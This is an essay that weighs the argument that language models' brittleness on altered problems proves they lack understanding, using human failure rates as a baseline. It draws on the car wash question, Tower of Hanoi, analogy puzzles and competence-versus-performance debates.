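# Human brittleness as the baseline for judging machine generalization failures

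## The argument from brittleness and the reply that people fail too

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its core is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion of them. During training, the network receives passages with the last word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses the example of a professor who gave a student "a lower grade than he", where "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. After each guess, a separate program adjusts the weights to give the actual next word a higher probability. Further training, much of it on the judgments of paid human workers, turns the network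 into a chatbot. Reasoning models are language models also trained to write out intermediate steps before answering.

A model that could only repeat its training text would be of little use, so developers want models that generalize, meaning that they succeed on material the training data did not contain. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates this on a small scale. Bhatia wrote out solutions to the 15 puzzle, the sliding-tile game, as sentences in a language of 17 symbols, to train a model to continue them. If the model could finish the sentence for any scrambled grid, not just those in its training data, one could argue that it had learned the puzzle.

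Now take two problems in arithmetic:

- A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 15 rolls. How many rolls are left?
- A librarian fills 7 shelves with 9 books each and lends out 20 books, 4 of them with torn covers. How many books are left?

Both problems require a multiplication and then a subtraction, and the answers are 33 and 43. The librarian problem differs from the baker problem only by surface changes, which are changes to the wording, names, numbers or setting that leave the structure the same. The torn covers don't affect the answer. Other changes, such as leaving one shelf empty, alter the solution in a way that a competent solver would easily allow for. Brittleness is failure after either kind of change, as when a solver gets the baker problem right but the librarian problem wrong. A robust solver still succeeds after such changes.

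### The argument

Many people who see a language model fail the librarian problem conclude that it never understood the baker problem either. Set out in full, the reasoning is this:

1. Whoever understands a subject performs robustly in it.
2. This system does not perform robustly in it.
3. So this system does not understand it.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1, the robustness premise, applies to everyone who understands anything, including people. "Understanding" must mean something other than robust performance here, or the premise is true by definition and the conclusion only repeats premise 2. A workable definition is a grasp of how or why something works, which a tester can look for by asking for explanations, having someone sort problems by their structure, or posing what-if questions.

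Sceptics have mostly focused on premise 2, collecting examples of failure. In *Math is hard*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) discussed a model that still got many long multiplications wrong after being trained on 50 million arithmetic records. He wrote that hitting 70 percent would be great for free throws in basketball, but that 47,323 times 19,223 is always 909,690,029 and nobody gets credit for coming close. He concluded in the post's subtitle that such models "still don’t truly understand multiplication".

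The example draws on a theory of how neural networks learn. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus described them as function approximators and added that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function". Someone who has learned long multiplication has a procedure that works on numbers of any length, whereas an approximator does well near its training examples and worse further away. *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* traces the idea to experiments Marcus published in 1998, in which small networks generalized modestly but made crude errors on very simple problems far from their training examples. On this theory, an altered problem is a good test because it is further from the examples the network trained on.

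By 2025 the multiplication failure had been fixed in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which could multiply nine-digit numbers exactly. Marcus had argued in a 2022 post, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that such repairs fix particular examples without supplying the missing model of the world, and that a determined tester will soon find new failures. In 2025 he found some in a study from Apple. His *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* reports the study's results on the Tower of Hanoi, a game in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A version of Anthropic's Claude solved the seven-disc game less than 80 percent of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc game. Giving the models the solution procedure did not help.

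When OpenAI released a broad set of new mathematical results from an unreleased model in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, allowed that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence, but wrote that it might also have no generality at all outside a field where software can check the answers. His position is consistent because the argument always concerns a particular subject. But premise 2 must then be established again for each subject and each generation of models, and it no longer holds for multiplication.

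Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, count brittleness among the "key indicators" that AI systems lack understanding. In their account, human understanding rests on concepts, which are internal models of things, situations and causes. Concepts let people make robust predictions, generalize, draw analogies, reason about what would have happened otherwise, and explain themselves to others.

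Their best example is an older language model called BERT, which came close to human scores on a test of choosing which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test so that those words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly chance. This example supports the brittleness argument well because the alteration removed a particular shortcut, so the drop showed how BERT had been succeeding. Few of the failures people cite have such a clear explanation.

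Mitchell repeats the charge with newer evidence in a more recent essay in The Yale Review. One example, again from researchers at Apple, is a word problem about a boy who picks kiwis over three days, with the added remark that five of them were smaller than average. The remark doesn't change the total of 190, but all the models the researchers tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such variations. Mitchell calls such errors "unhumanlike" and quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

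### The reply

Those last remarks compare machines with people, but the numbered argument contains no such comparison. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) point out this gap in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*. When critics treat failures to generalize as proof of mere pattern matching, they imply that human behavior does not show the same failures. That assumption has to be tested, and Studdiford and Lupyan go on to test it with people and 46 language models. In one simple human case they cite, people who can correctly state how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for odd.

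We can apply the same argument to people: anyone who understands even numbers performs robustly with them, these people do not, so these people do not understand even numbers. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. If it is false and the failures are real, the robustness premise is false as it stands and cannot be used against machines.

The reply that people fail too is older than language models. Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, used it against what he called the mathematical objection. Results in logic, including one of his own, show that for any digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer. Critics took this to prove that machines have a limitation that the human mind does not. Turing answered that nobody had proved the human mind to be free of it. He added that people feel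 superior when they catch a machine in an error, but that "we too often give wrong answers to questions ourselves" to be justified in being very pleased when a machine does. Three years earlier, in a lecture excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he had said that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent".

Turing's reply is not a perfect fit for today's debate, because he was discussing exotic questions on which a machine provably must fail, while today's sceptics cite ordinary questions about kiwis. He also thought that an examiner could learn something from altered questions. Later in the same paper he describes an oral examination, used to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". The examiner asks a machine that has written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's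 day", and then tries "a winter's day". These are small changes to a familiar line. Turing plainly thought that good answers to them would count in the machine's favor, but he would not have treated a wrong answer as settling the matter against it.

Scott Alexander (2022) replied to Marcus in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. He put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right compared with GPT-3's 63 percent, and asked whether the child could model the world. One child is not a sample, but the argument only requires that readers be unwilling to infer from a score of 73 percent that the child understands nothing. Alexander asked the same question about adults who fail the Linda problem. They read a description of a woman called Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller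 is a bank teller.

Marcus partly accepts the point. In his post on the Apple study, he calls it a weakness in the study's argument that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. His main response is that people invented computers to be reliable in ways people are not, and that nobody should want an artificial general intelligence that forgets to carry the one. That is a good reason to demand robustness from a machine before trusting it with anything important, but it has no bearing on understanding, because even a pocket calculator meets that demand. He also responds that people who fail at eight discs often do so for lack of memory, and that a computer with gigabytes of memory should not fail for that reason. This response does bear on understanding. Marcus is claiming that the same failure has different causes in people and machines, which is a different argument from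 the numbered one and needs evidence about causes.

### Three ways out

Someone who wants to keep the brittleness argument has three options.

One response is to accept the result and say that people do not understand either. This is surely right for some people and some subjects, and one can consistently say it about everyone and every subject. But then the argument no longer separates machines from people, and saying that a language model doesn't understand stops being a criticism if it applies equally to the person saying it.

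Another option is to weaken the robustness premise to say that whoever understands a subject *usually* performs robustly in it, or does so when rested, attentive and not in a hurry. This is much more believable, but it also weakens the conclusion. A failure is then evidence of missing understanding rather than proof, and its strength as evidence depends on how often those who do understand fail in the same way.

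The remaining option is to make the premise comparative and say that the model fails where someone who understands would not. Most sceptics probably meant this all along, since they so often use the word "unhumanlike". *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) develops the argument most carefully. It starts from all the ways people interpret a concept, rightly or wrongly. It defines a keystone as a set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. Exams work because such sets exist. A model that passes a keystone and still gets the concept wrong elsewhere has "potemkin understanding", a pattern of answers that no human interpretation would produce.

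The experiment used the definition of a concept as its keystone. Seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they wrongly answered a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions about whether something was an instance of it, compared with the half expected from guessing. They also failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an instance or to edit one.

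Those are high failure rates, though the models date from 2025 and before. The argument also relies on a factual claim about people, that those who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues support this claim with examples of mistakes that in their judgment nobody who understood would make, not with human scores on the same tasks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students routinely memorize definitions and standard problem types and pass exams without deep understanding. If so, a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. The researchers did try stricter keystones, which required correct uses as well as a definition, and the models' later performance improved only modestly. That answers part of the objection but provides no data about people.

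The comparative version of the argument needs a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of specified people, under specified conditions, on the same changes. For example, Marcus says that a bright and patient seven-year-old can play the Tower of Hanoi with practice. But the shortest solution takes 127 moves with seven discs and 255 with eight, and by then many adults make mistakes too. Whether a model "fails where a person would not" therefore depends on the number of discs, and presumably also on whether the person has pencil and paper and how long they get. Without measurements, a critic has to imagine the human score, and people tend to imagine it too high, a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

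The people in the baseline must also understand the subject, and the researcher has to select them by some test other than robustness. If the researcher excludes everyone who fails an altered problem, on the ground that they cannot have understood the subject, the human score will always be perfect.

A single measurement will not work for all failures. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe some errors that people typically avoid and others that reproduce well-known human biases. The comparative premise may well hold for the first kind and fail for the second.

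### What the reply cannot do

Suppose somebody did all this properly and found that people who understand arithmetic are exactly as brittle as some language model. That would refute the brittleness argument against that model, but it wouldn't show that the model understands arithmetic.

Two students could both get the librarian problem wrong for different reasons. One understands the problem but lets the torn covers distract her and subtracts 4 books too many. The other has learned that "each" means multiply and "sells" means subtract, but has no rule for "lends out". Their scores are the same despite this difference in understanding. A person and a machine could be equally brittle and differ in the same way.

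In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) rebuts four common criticisms of neural networks, including brittleness, but says his rebuttals are not meant to establish that the networks are intelligent. Alexander goes further and suggests that human reasoning itself grows out of pattern matching, as a language model's might. That is a separate, positive claim about how minds work, and in the same essay he says he is close to 50-50 on it.

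Some arguments against machine understanding don't depend on errors. Mitchell and Krakauer report several, including the view that training on text teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning. On this view, people know what a tickle is because they have bodies, while a language model has only the word. A critic who holds it would say the same of a model that solved every altered problem it was given.

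## How much one failure says about understanding

If a failure is evidence of missing understanding rather than proof, one can ask how strong the evidence is. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio. Call the failure F. The ratio compares the probability of F in a system that does not understand with its probability in a system that does:

likelihood ratio = P(F | no understanding) / P(F | understanding)

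The vertical bar means "given". Multiplying the ratio by the odds you held before the failure gives the odds you should hold after it. If you thought a system was equally likely to lack understanding or have it, your odds were 1 to 1. A failure with a ratio of 4 raises the odds that it lacks understanding to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

No probability is greater than 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 / P(F | understanding). This cap is useful because it requires no theory of how a system without understanding would behave, only an estimate of how often those who understand fail. A human baseline can provide that estimate if the people in it understand the subject and a machine with the same understanding would fail about as often. If such people fail once in a hundred tries, a failure can multiply the odds by at most 100, and if they fail half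 the time, by at most 2.

### The car wash question

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots about a plan to wash a car and added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), and the question spread widely.

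Opper, a company that sells access to many language models through a single service, then put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 answered "walk" and 11 "drive" when asked once. Opper asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were wrong every time, and 15 were sometimes right. The wrong answers used similar reasoning: 50 meters is a short distance, and walking saves fuel.

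Many readers objected that people would fail too, so Opper had Rapidata, a firm that collects human judgments through mobile apps, ask 10,000 people. 71.5 percent chose "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected.

Almost every adult knows that a car must be present to be washed, so these people are close to a sample of people who understand. Their failure rate was 28.5 percent, and 1 / 0.285 is about 3.5. A single answer of "walk" can therefore multiply the odds against understanding by at most 3.5. Someone who started at even odds should then be at most 78 percent sure that the model doesn't understand. Someone who started out 90 percent sure that it does understand should still be at least 72 percent sure.

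The ratio reaches its cap of about 3.5 only if a system without understanding would always answer "walk". If it picked at random, it would fail half the time, and the ratio would be only about 1.75. The models' explanations do look as if they come from a fixed rule that short distances are for walking, so the true ratio for many models is probably closer to 3.5.

### How good is the human figure?

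The 28.5 percent figure has several weaknesses. Opper, the vendor that published it, released the full data, but its article also recommends its own tools for improving models' answers. The people also answered casually. Teikari (2026), in *Rapidata vs. Prolific*, explains that Rapidata's respondents are unpaid app users who choose to answer a few questions instead of watching an advertisement. They saw two buttons and gave no reasons, while the models had to fill in a reasoning field.

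We can roughly correct for carelessness. Teikari, who works for Rapidata, gave its users 300 easy questions that asked which of two pictures matched a line of text. Individual answers were right 91.6 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent on Prolific, a platform with a paid and vetted panel. If random tapping caused all the errors by Rapidata's users, about 17 percent of their answers were random, since half of the random taps would be right by luck. If the same share tapped at random on the car wash question, the attentive respondents would have failed it about 24 percent of the time, and the cap would rise only to about 4. The car wash question may, however, have attracted more careless answers than the pictures did.

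Better conditions make a much larger difference. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained raters paid 35 dollars an hour judged everyday choices with the same kind of hidden requirement, and they chose the required action in 96.5 percent of their ratings. The remaining 3.5 percent puts the cap at about 29. Li and colleagues call this human score optimistic because they used the same ratings to decide which scenarios to keep, so the real cap for such raters is somewhat lower. Even so, the most we can learn from a failure of this kind varies several-fold with who the people are and how carefully they answer.

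The wording is also a problem, because people don't normally ask whether to walk somewhere if walking would be pointless. A cooperative listener might therefore suppose that the car is already at the car wash, or that the trip is to buy soap. An IBM article describes a public split between AI sceptics and people who blamed the prompt for leaving too much out. If some of the 28.5 percent made such an assumption, their "walk" was not an error and the figure is too high, though nobody knows by how much.

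The evidence on wording is mixed for the models. In Opper's poll, *I want to wash my car*, the question ended by asking whether to walk to the car wash "or take my car". All six models answered correctly, including GPT-5.4, which had answered "walk" to the original wording. But the new wording mentions taking the car, which is most of the solution. Jo removed the ambiguity with less of a hint by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway. The model still recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials, so for this model at least, uncertainty about where the car was cannot be the main explanation for the failures.

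### Ten failures in a row

Thirty-three models failed all ten repeated runs, which looks far more damning than one failure. Whether it is depends on how errors are spread among people who understand. The chance that a randomly chosen person fails ten times in a row is the average, over everyone, of each person's own failure rate raised to the tenth power. The same overall rate of 28.5 percent can give very different results:

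| Errors among people who understand | Chance of ten failures in a row | Cap on the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone fails 28.5% of the time, independently on each try | 3.5 in a million | about 280,000 |
| 10% of people always fail, and the rest fail about 21% of the time | 10% | 10 |
| 28.5% of people always fail, and the rest never do | 28.5% | 3.5 |

If errors are momentary slips, ten in a row are close to conclusive evidence of a lack of understanding. But if the same people fail every time because they keep reading the question the same way, the other nine failures don't raise the cap. As the middle row shows, if just one person in ten always fails, the cap falls from 280,000 to 10.

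Rapidata's survey can't distinguish between these cases, because it measured how many people failed, not how often each person failed. This is also a reason to be wary of Wunderlich's remark that GPT-5, which was right in seven runs out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. The survey's result could come from a population in which 71.5 percent of people are always right and the rest always wrong, and then no individual would behave like GPT-5. A proper baseline would require asking the same people repeatedly, with enough time between attempts or enough variation in the wording that they don't repeat a remembered answer. Psychologists have some retest data of this kind for other problems, which a later section covers.

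There is also direct evidence that a model can fail repeatedly without lacking the relevant knowledge. Wunderlich concluded that the correct answer was not accessible to the 33 models that never gave it, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model also failed all 20 times Jo asked it a version of the question with the distance changed to 100 meters. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself in 95 percent of cases. Jo concedes that this follow-up question is leading, and even a system that understood nothing might change its answer in response.

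Another of Jo's results is harder to dismiss. Jo told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, a format people use to prepare for job interviews. The format added no facts about cars, but with it the model answered correctly in 17 of 20 trials. In all 17, it had described the task as getting the car to the car wash.

The same instruction did not work in every prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports a follow-up on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 trials when given only this instruction. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts like those used in commercial products, the model was right in 0 and 6 trials out of 20. Repeating one prompt ten times therefore doesn't show how a model would do with other prompts, even if it fails every time.

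### Later models

By June 2026, Opper had published another poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, which used the original wording. In it, 22 models recommended walking and 12 correctly recommended driving. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were wrong. Each model answered only once, and single answers are unreliable. Grok 4 had been right ten times out of ten in February but answered "walk" in this poll.

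By then the question was also famous. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searches the web, answered "drive" and identified the question as a known benchmark called the car wash test. A right answer obtained that way is little evidence of understanding. In February, Sonar Pro had given the right answer in its single run on the even odder grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-meter drive.

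Right answers can also mislead in a less obvious way. Li and colleagues point out that a model that takes the car into account will answer "drive", but so will a model that always recommends driving as the safer choice. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card can separate the two, because walking is then the sensible answer.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of new scenarios on this plan. In each pair, changing a word or two removed the hidden requirement. They tested the July 2026 versions of ten models. When the requirement applied, the strongest models nearly always respected it, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so every time. But when it had been removed, all ten models still acted on it in 12 to 39 percent of trials, compared with about 10 percent for the human raters. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions apart better than the raters did, and the difference was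 slight.

The original weakness also remained. In scenarios that require bringing an object along, the models were right 73 percent of the time, compared with at least 92 percent for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, they recommended driving in only 46 percent of trials on average. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

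### How a question becomes famous

The car wash question was put to 53 models and 10,000 people because four chatbots had failed it. If they had answered "drive", nobody would have posted it. Selecting questions this way weakens the evidence.

A system that understands everyday life might still get 1 percent of everyday questions wrong, more or less at random. A critic who tried 500 questions on it would have a 99.3 percent chance of finding at least one failure. For a system that understands nothing and fails a fifth of the time, the chance would be practically 100 percent. The likelihood ratio for finding at least one failure is therefore about 1.01, so a report of one failure should change almost nobody's mind about whether a system understands. The number of questions the critic had to try would help tell the two systems apart, but viral posts hardly ever mention it.

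Opper's test is better evidence than the original post, since most of its 53 models weren't used to choose the question. But language models are trained on much the same text and tend to share weaknesses, so a question chosen because four of them failed it is probably unusually hard for the others too.

Researchers often select this way on purpose. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions that hide an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers that make the question look like a calculation. They tried each draft on a strong model. If the model spotted the problem, they had the question rewritten to hide it better, and they kept only questions that had produced a failure. The best of the 12 models they then tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues say their questions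 are meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), also inspired by collections of chatbot failures, altered 25 famous puzzles so that the memorized solutions would be wrong.

Such tests are a sensible way to find faults, but comparing their results with an imagined human score is misleading. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) draws its 20 categories of question largely from reported failures of language models. Eight models averaged 40 percent on the category modeled on the car wash question. Tang writes that "every human immediately recognizes" the answer to one question in that category, about returning a rental car across the street, but acknowledges collecting no human answers. More than a quarter of Rapidata's respondents got the car wash question itself wrong.

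One could just as easily collect questions that people get wrong, such as the Linda problem or whether 798 is odd. A test made up only of questions that people got wrong and some computer program got right would make people seem to understand very little.

The selection of test items can also favor people in less obvious ways. Li and colleagues fixed their 100 scenarios before showing them to any model, so they could not have chosen them because models failed. But they kept a scenario only if at least four out of five raters agreed on the answer, so they discarded the ones people were most likely to get wrong.

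## Competence, performance and fair comparison

The cap on the likelihood ratio assumes that a machine that understands a subject would fail about as often as people who understand it. That can be false even if their understanding is identical. Two people who understand long multiplication equally well will get very different scores if only one of them has a pencil. Linguists and psychologists call what a system can do under ideal conditions its competence, and what it does on a given occasion its performance.

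In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of it. English speakers occasionally say "swimmed", and most lose their way in a sentence such as "The dog that the cat that the boy fed scratched barked." In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone attributes such failures to limits on things like memory and attention, not to ignorance of English. English speakers who know no Mandarin also fail to understand Mandarin sentences, but they fail because they lack knowledge of the language.

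This lets defenders of the robustness premise account for people who think 798 is odd. They can say that anyone who understands a subject has the *competence* to perform robustly in it, even if they sometimes make mistakes. But then premise 2 has to be that the machine lacks this competence, and a list of wrong answers doesn't show that until somebody has ruled out other causes.

### Cohen's defense of human reasoning

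The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen took the excuse as far as it will go in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981). Psychologists had been reporting systematic errors in how people handle logic and probability. Cohen argued that no experiment could show ordinary people's reasoning competence to be faulty:

1. Calling an answer irrational requires a standard of good reasoning.
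2. We can only justify such a standard by starting from ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences and working them into a consistent system.
3. A theory of people's reasoning competence starts from the same intuitions and idealizes them in the same way.
4. So the competence and the standard must agree, and the errors must come from somewhere else.

Cohen suggested other sources, including misleading conditions that act like optical illusions, a lack of schooling in statistics, and experimenters who applied the wrong standard.

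Critics attacked step 2. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already pointed out in 1980 that some people accept the gambler's fallacy even after thinking it over. They believe a number that hasn't come up for a while is more likely to come up next, and a nineteenth-century logic textbook taught this as fact. If considered intuitions were enough to justify a standard, the fallacy would be good reasoning for these people. Keith Stanovich and Richard West added an empirical objection in 2000. They found that people who made errors on one reasoning task tended to make them on others too, whereas random slips should be unrelated.

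Cohen's argument doesn't extend to machines, because the standard of good reasoning comes from human intuitions and nothing guarantees that a machine's competence will match it. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore excuse people and not machines without contradiction. But human scores then become useless as a baseline, since no score, however low, could count against human competence. The argument also covers only general standards of reasoning, and doesn't show that any particular person understands fractions.

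For both people and machines, we can test the more modest excuse that a particular obstacle caused a particular failure.

### Three rules for a fair test

Psychologists who study infants routinely test such excuses. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Infants who watched a puppet show instead stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they seemed to expect things to fall. Firestone wants the same care in comparisons between people and machines, and draws three rules from experiments, all from 2020 or earlier, on neural networks that label pictures.

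One rule for a fair comparison is to give the machine human limits. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, while a person looks at a screen through imperfect eyes. So when changes too small for people to notice make a network call a cat a dog, the error doesn't necessarily show that networks process pictures very differently from people, as many researchers concluded. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that would still fool them. The changes that worked made the cat look doglike, and people who saw the altered picture only briefly also called it a dog.

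Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". A person would describe such a pattern as gray bars on a swirling background, but the network can only output labels from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people pick from such labels, they chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. Above-chance agreement can still include a lot of disagreement, so the restricted choice explains only part of why the network's labels seem strange.

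The remaining rule is to fit the task to each participant, even if the materials then differ. Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognize an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. The networks' accuracy declined gradually, which seemed to show a basic difference in how they see, but the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing a network, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

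Some failures remain even when the comparison is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one of these problems people need about six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone finds nothing unfair in the comparison that could explain this. Weaker eyesight wouldn't have helped the networks, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and nothing about the simple shapes favored people. Even ducklings can learn to tell same from different. Firestone concludes that these networks really differed from people in what they could learn.

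### Obstacles for language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply this thinking to language models and describe two biases. They call one of them auxiliary oversight. It is the assumption that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack the ability. This overlooks auxiliary factors, which are things outside the ability being tested that lower the score. They identify at least three kinds:

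- **Task demands.** A test may require something besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank asked models which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". To answer, a model has to make an explicit judgment about grammar and report it as a number. Hu and Frank also simply compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, and by that measure the models often did better.
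- **Too little computation.** A model that has to answer immediately can do only a limited amount of computation first. Writing out intermediate steps allows it to do more. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can take extra steps internally, without writing anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the blank were too big. After a few steps the model preferred "jars" for the blank, and after more steps it preferred "glow sticks".
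- **Interference.** A network may contain a good method along with something that gets in its way. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the kind used for clock times, where 9 plus 5 is 2. When they looked inside, they found that a general method had formed while the network was still doing badly on new sums. Answers it had memorized earlier were interfering, and its scores improved once further training had removed them.

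Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, instead of asking it whether they are grammatical, is controversial. In *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Millière reports that Leivada, Dentella and their colleagues object that this is unfair to people, because nobody can obtain such probabilities from a person. That is a good reason not to compare model and human scores directly, but it is a weaker objection if we only want to know whether the model is sensitive to the difference between "has" and "have".

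Interference is the most awkward kind of failure for both critics and defenders of models. When a model gives the memorized answer to an altered puzzle, a critic says that it is reciting, and a defender can say that recitation is overriding a sound method. Both may be right. People who misjudge 798 seem to have a similar problem, since they know the rule but something about the number's appearance overrides it. To find out whether a model has a sound method, researchers have to examine its internal workings, as Nanda and colleagues did.

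The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the tendency to treat any difference from the human method as evidence that a model's method isn't general, even when the model does as well as people. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a model that had memorized an enormous table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. A model with a general procedure would be competent even if nobody adds that way. A difference in method matters when it predicts where a model will fail, as Marcus's theory of function approximators did for long multiplication, but the critic still has to find those failures to show that the method isn't general.

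### The nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", despite the plural nouns on either side. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested whether four versions of GPT-2 gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one in such sentences. The largest version was almost perfect when the words "near the cabinets" were left out, but when they were included, all four versions did worse than chance on "holds" in sentences with this pattern of singular and plural nouns.

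That is a striking case of brittleness, and the title says that people are different. The evidence about people came from an earlier experiment in Italian, which Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) describe in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. Sixty-one psychology students read sentences one word at a time, at two words a second, and reported any that contained a mistake. Each of the two sessions began with instructions and 40 practice sentences. After each of the 540 test sentences, the students saw on screen whether they had been right. Even with this help, they were only marginally better than chance on the hardest verb, the one corresponding to "holds".

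GPT-2 had no instructions, practice or feedback. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen pointed out this mismatch and gave language models a prompt containing a few examples before each test sentence. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as the students or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the students had faced. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that the students may at first have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

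The examples may have taught the models something instead of revealing what they could already do, but the same could be said of the students' far more extensive practice and feedback. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines the internal workings of two small models as they complete simple patterns, with between one and ten examples in the prompt. The same three-stage mechanism appears throughout, and more examples strengthen it. This fits the idea that examples can bring out an existing ability, although the patterns are far simpler than nested grammar. Either way, the original comparison was between trained people and untrained models, so it could not show that people have a competence that models lack.

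### The altered alphabets

A dispute about analogies is harder to settle. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 and 57 students puzzles such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" The answer is i j k m. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of puzzle.

Critics suspected that the puzzles were too similar to GPT-3's training data. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had suggested checking for this by changing a task's usual conditions, for example by doing arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. Only a general procedure should still work after the change. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied this check to the letter puzzles by shuffling the alphabet. They used people's scores only to confirm that the new puzzles were reasonable, not as evidence about GPT-3.

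Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with about 260 people. Each puzzle came with a made-up alphabet, which either had up to 20 letters out of place or consisted of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75 percent and did about equally well with every alphabet. GPT-4 averaged 45 percent, and its accuracy fell sharply when the alphabet changed. The gap was much smaller on harder puzzles. With one added complication, such as doubling every letter, people got 36 percent right and GPT-4 got 27 percent. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) reports that even children could transfer their puzzle-solving to new alphabets, while the models tested could not.

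Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the real obstacle was counting. To notice that a letter has moved two places along an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to keep track of positions, which language models of the time did badly. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), they let GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it wrote code that looked up each letter's position, and it then did about as well as people on a fully shuffled alphabet. The improvement came from using code, since the same version got only 22.5 percent when told not to use it, close to ordinary GPT-4's 21.7 percent.

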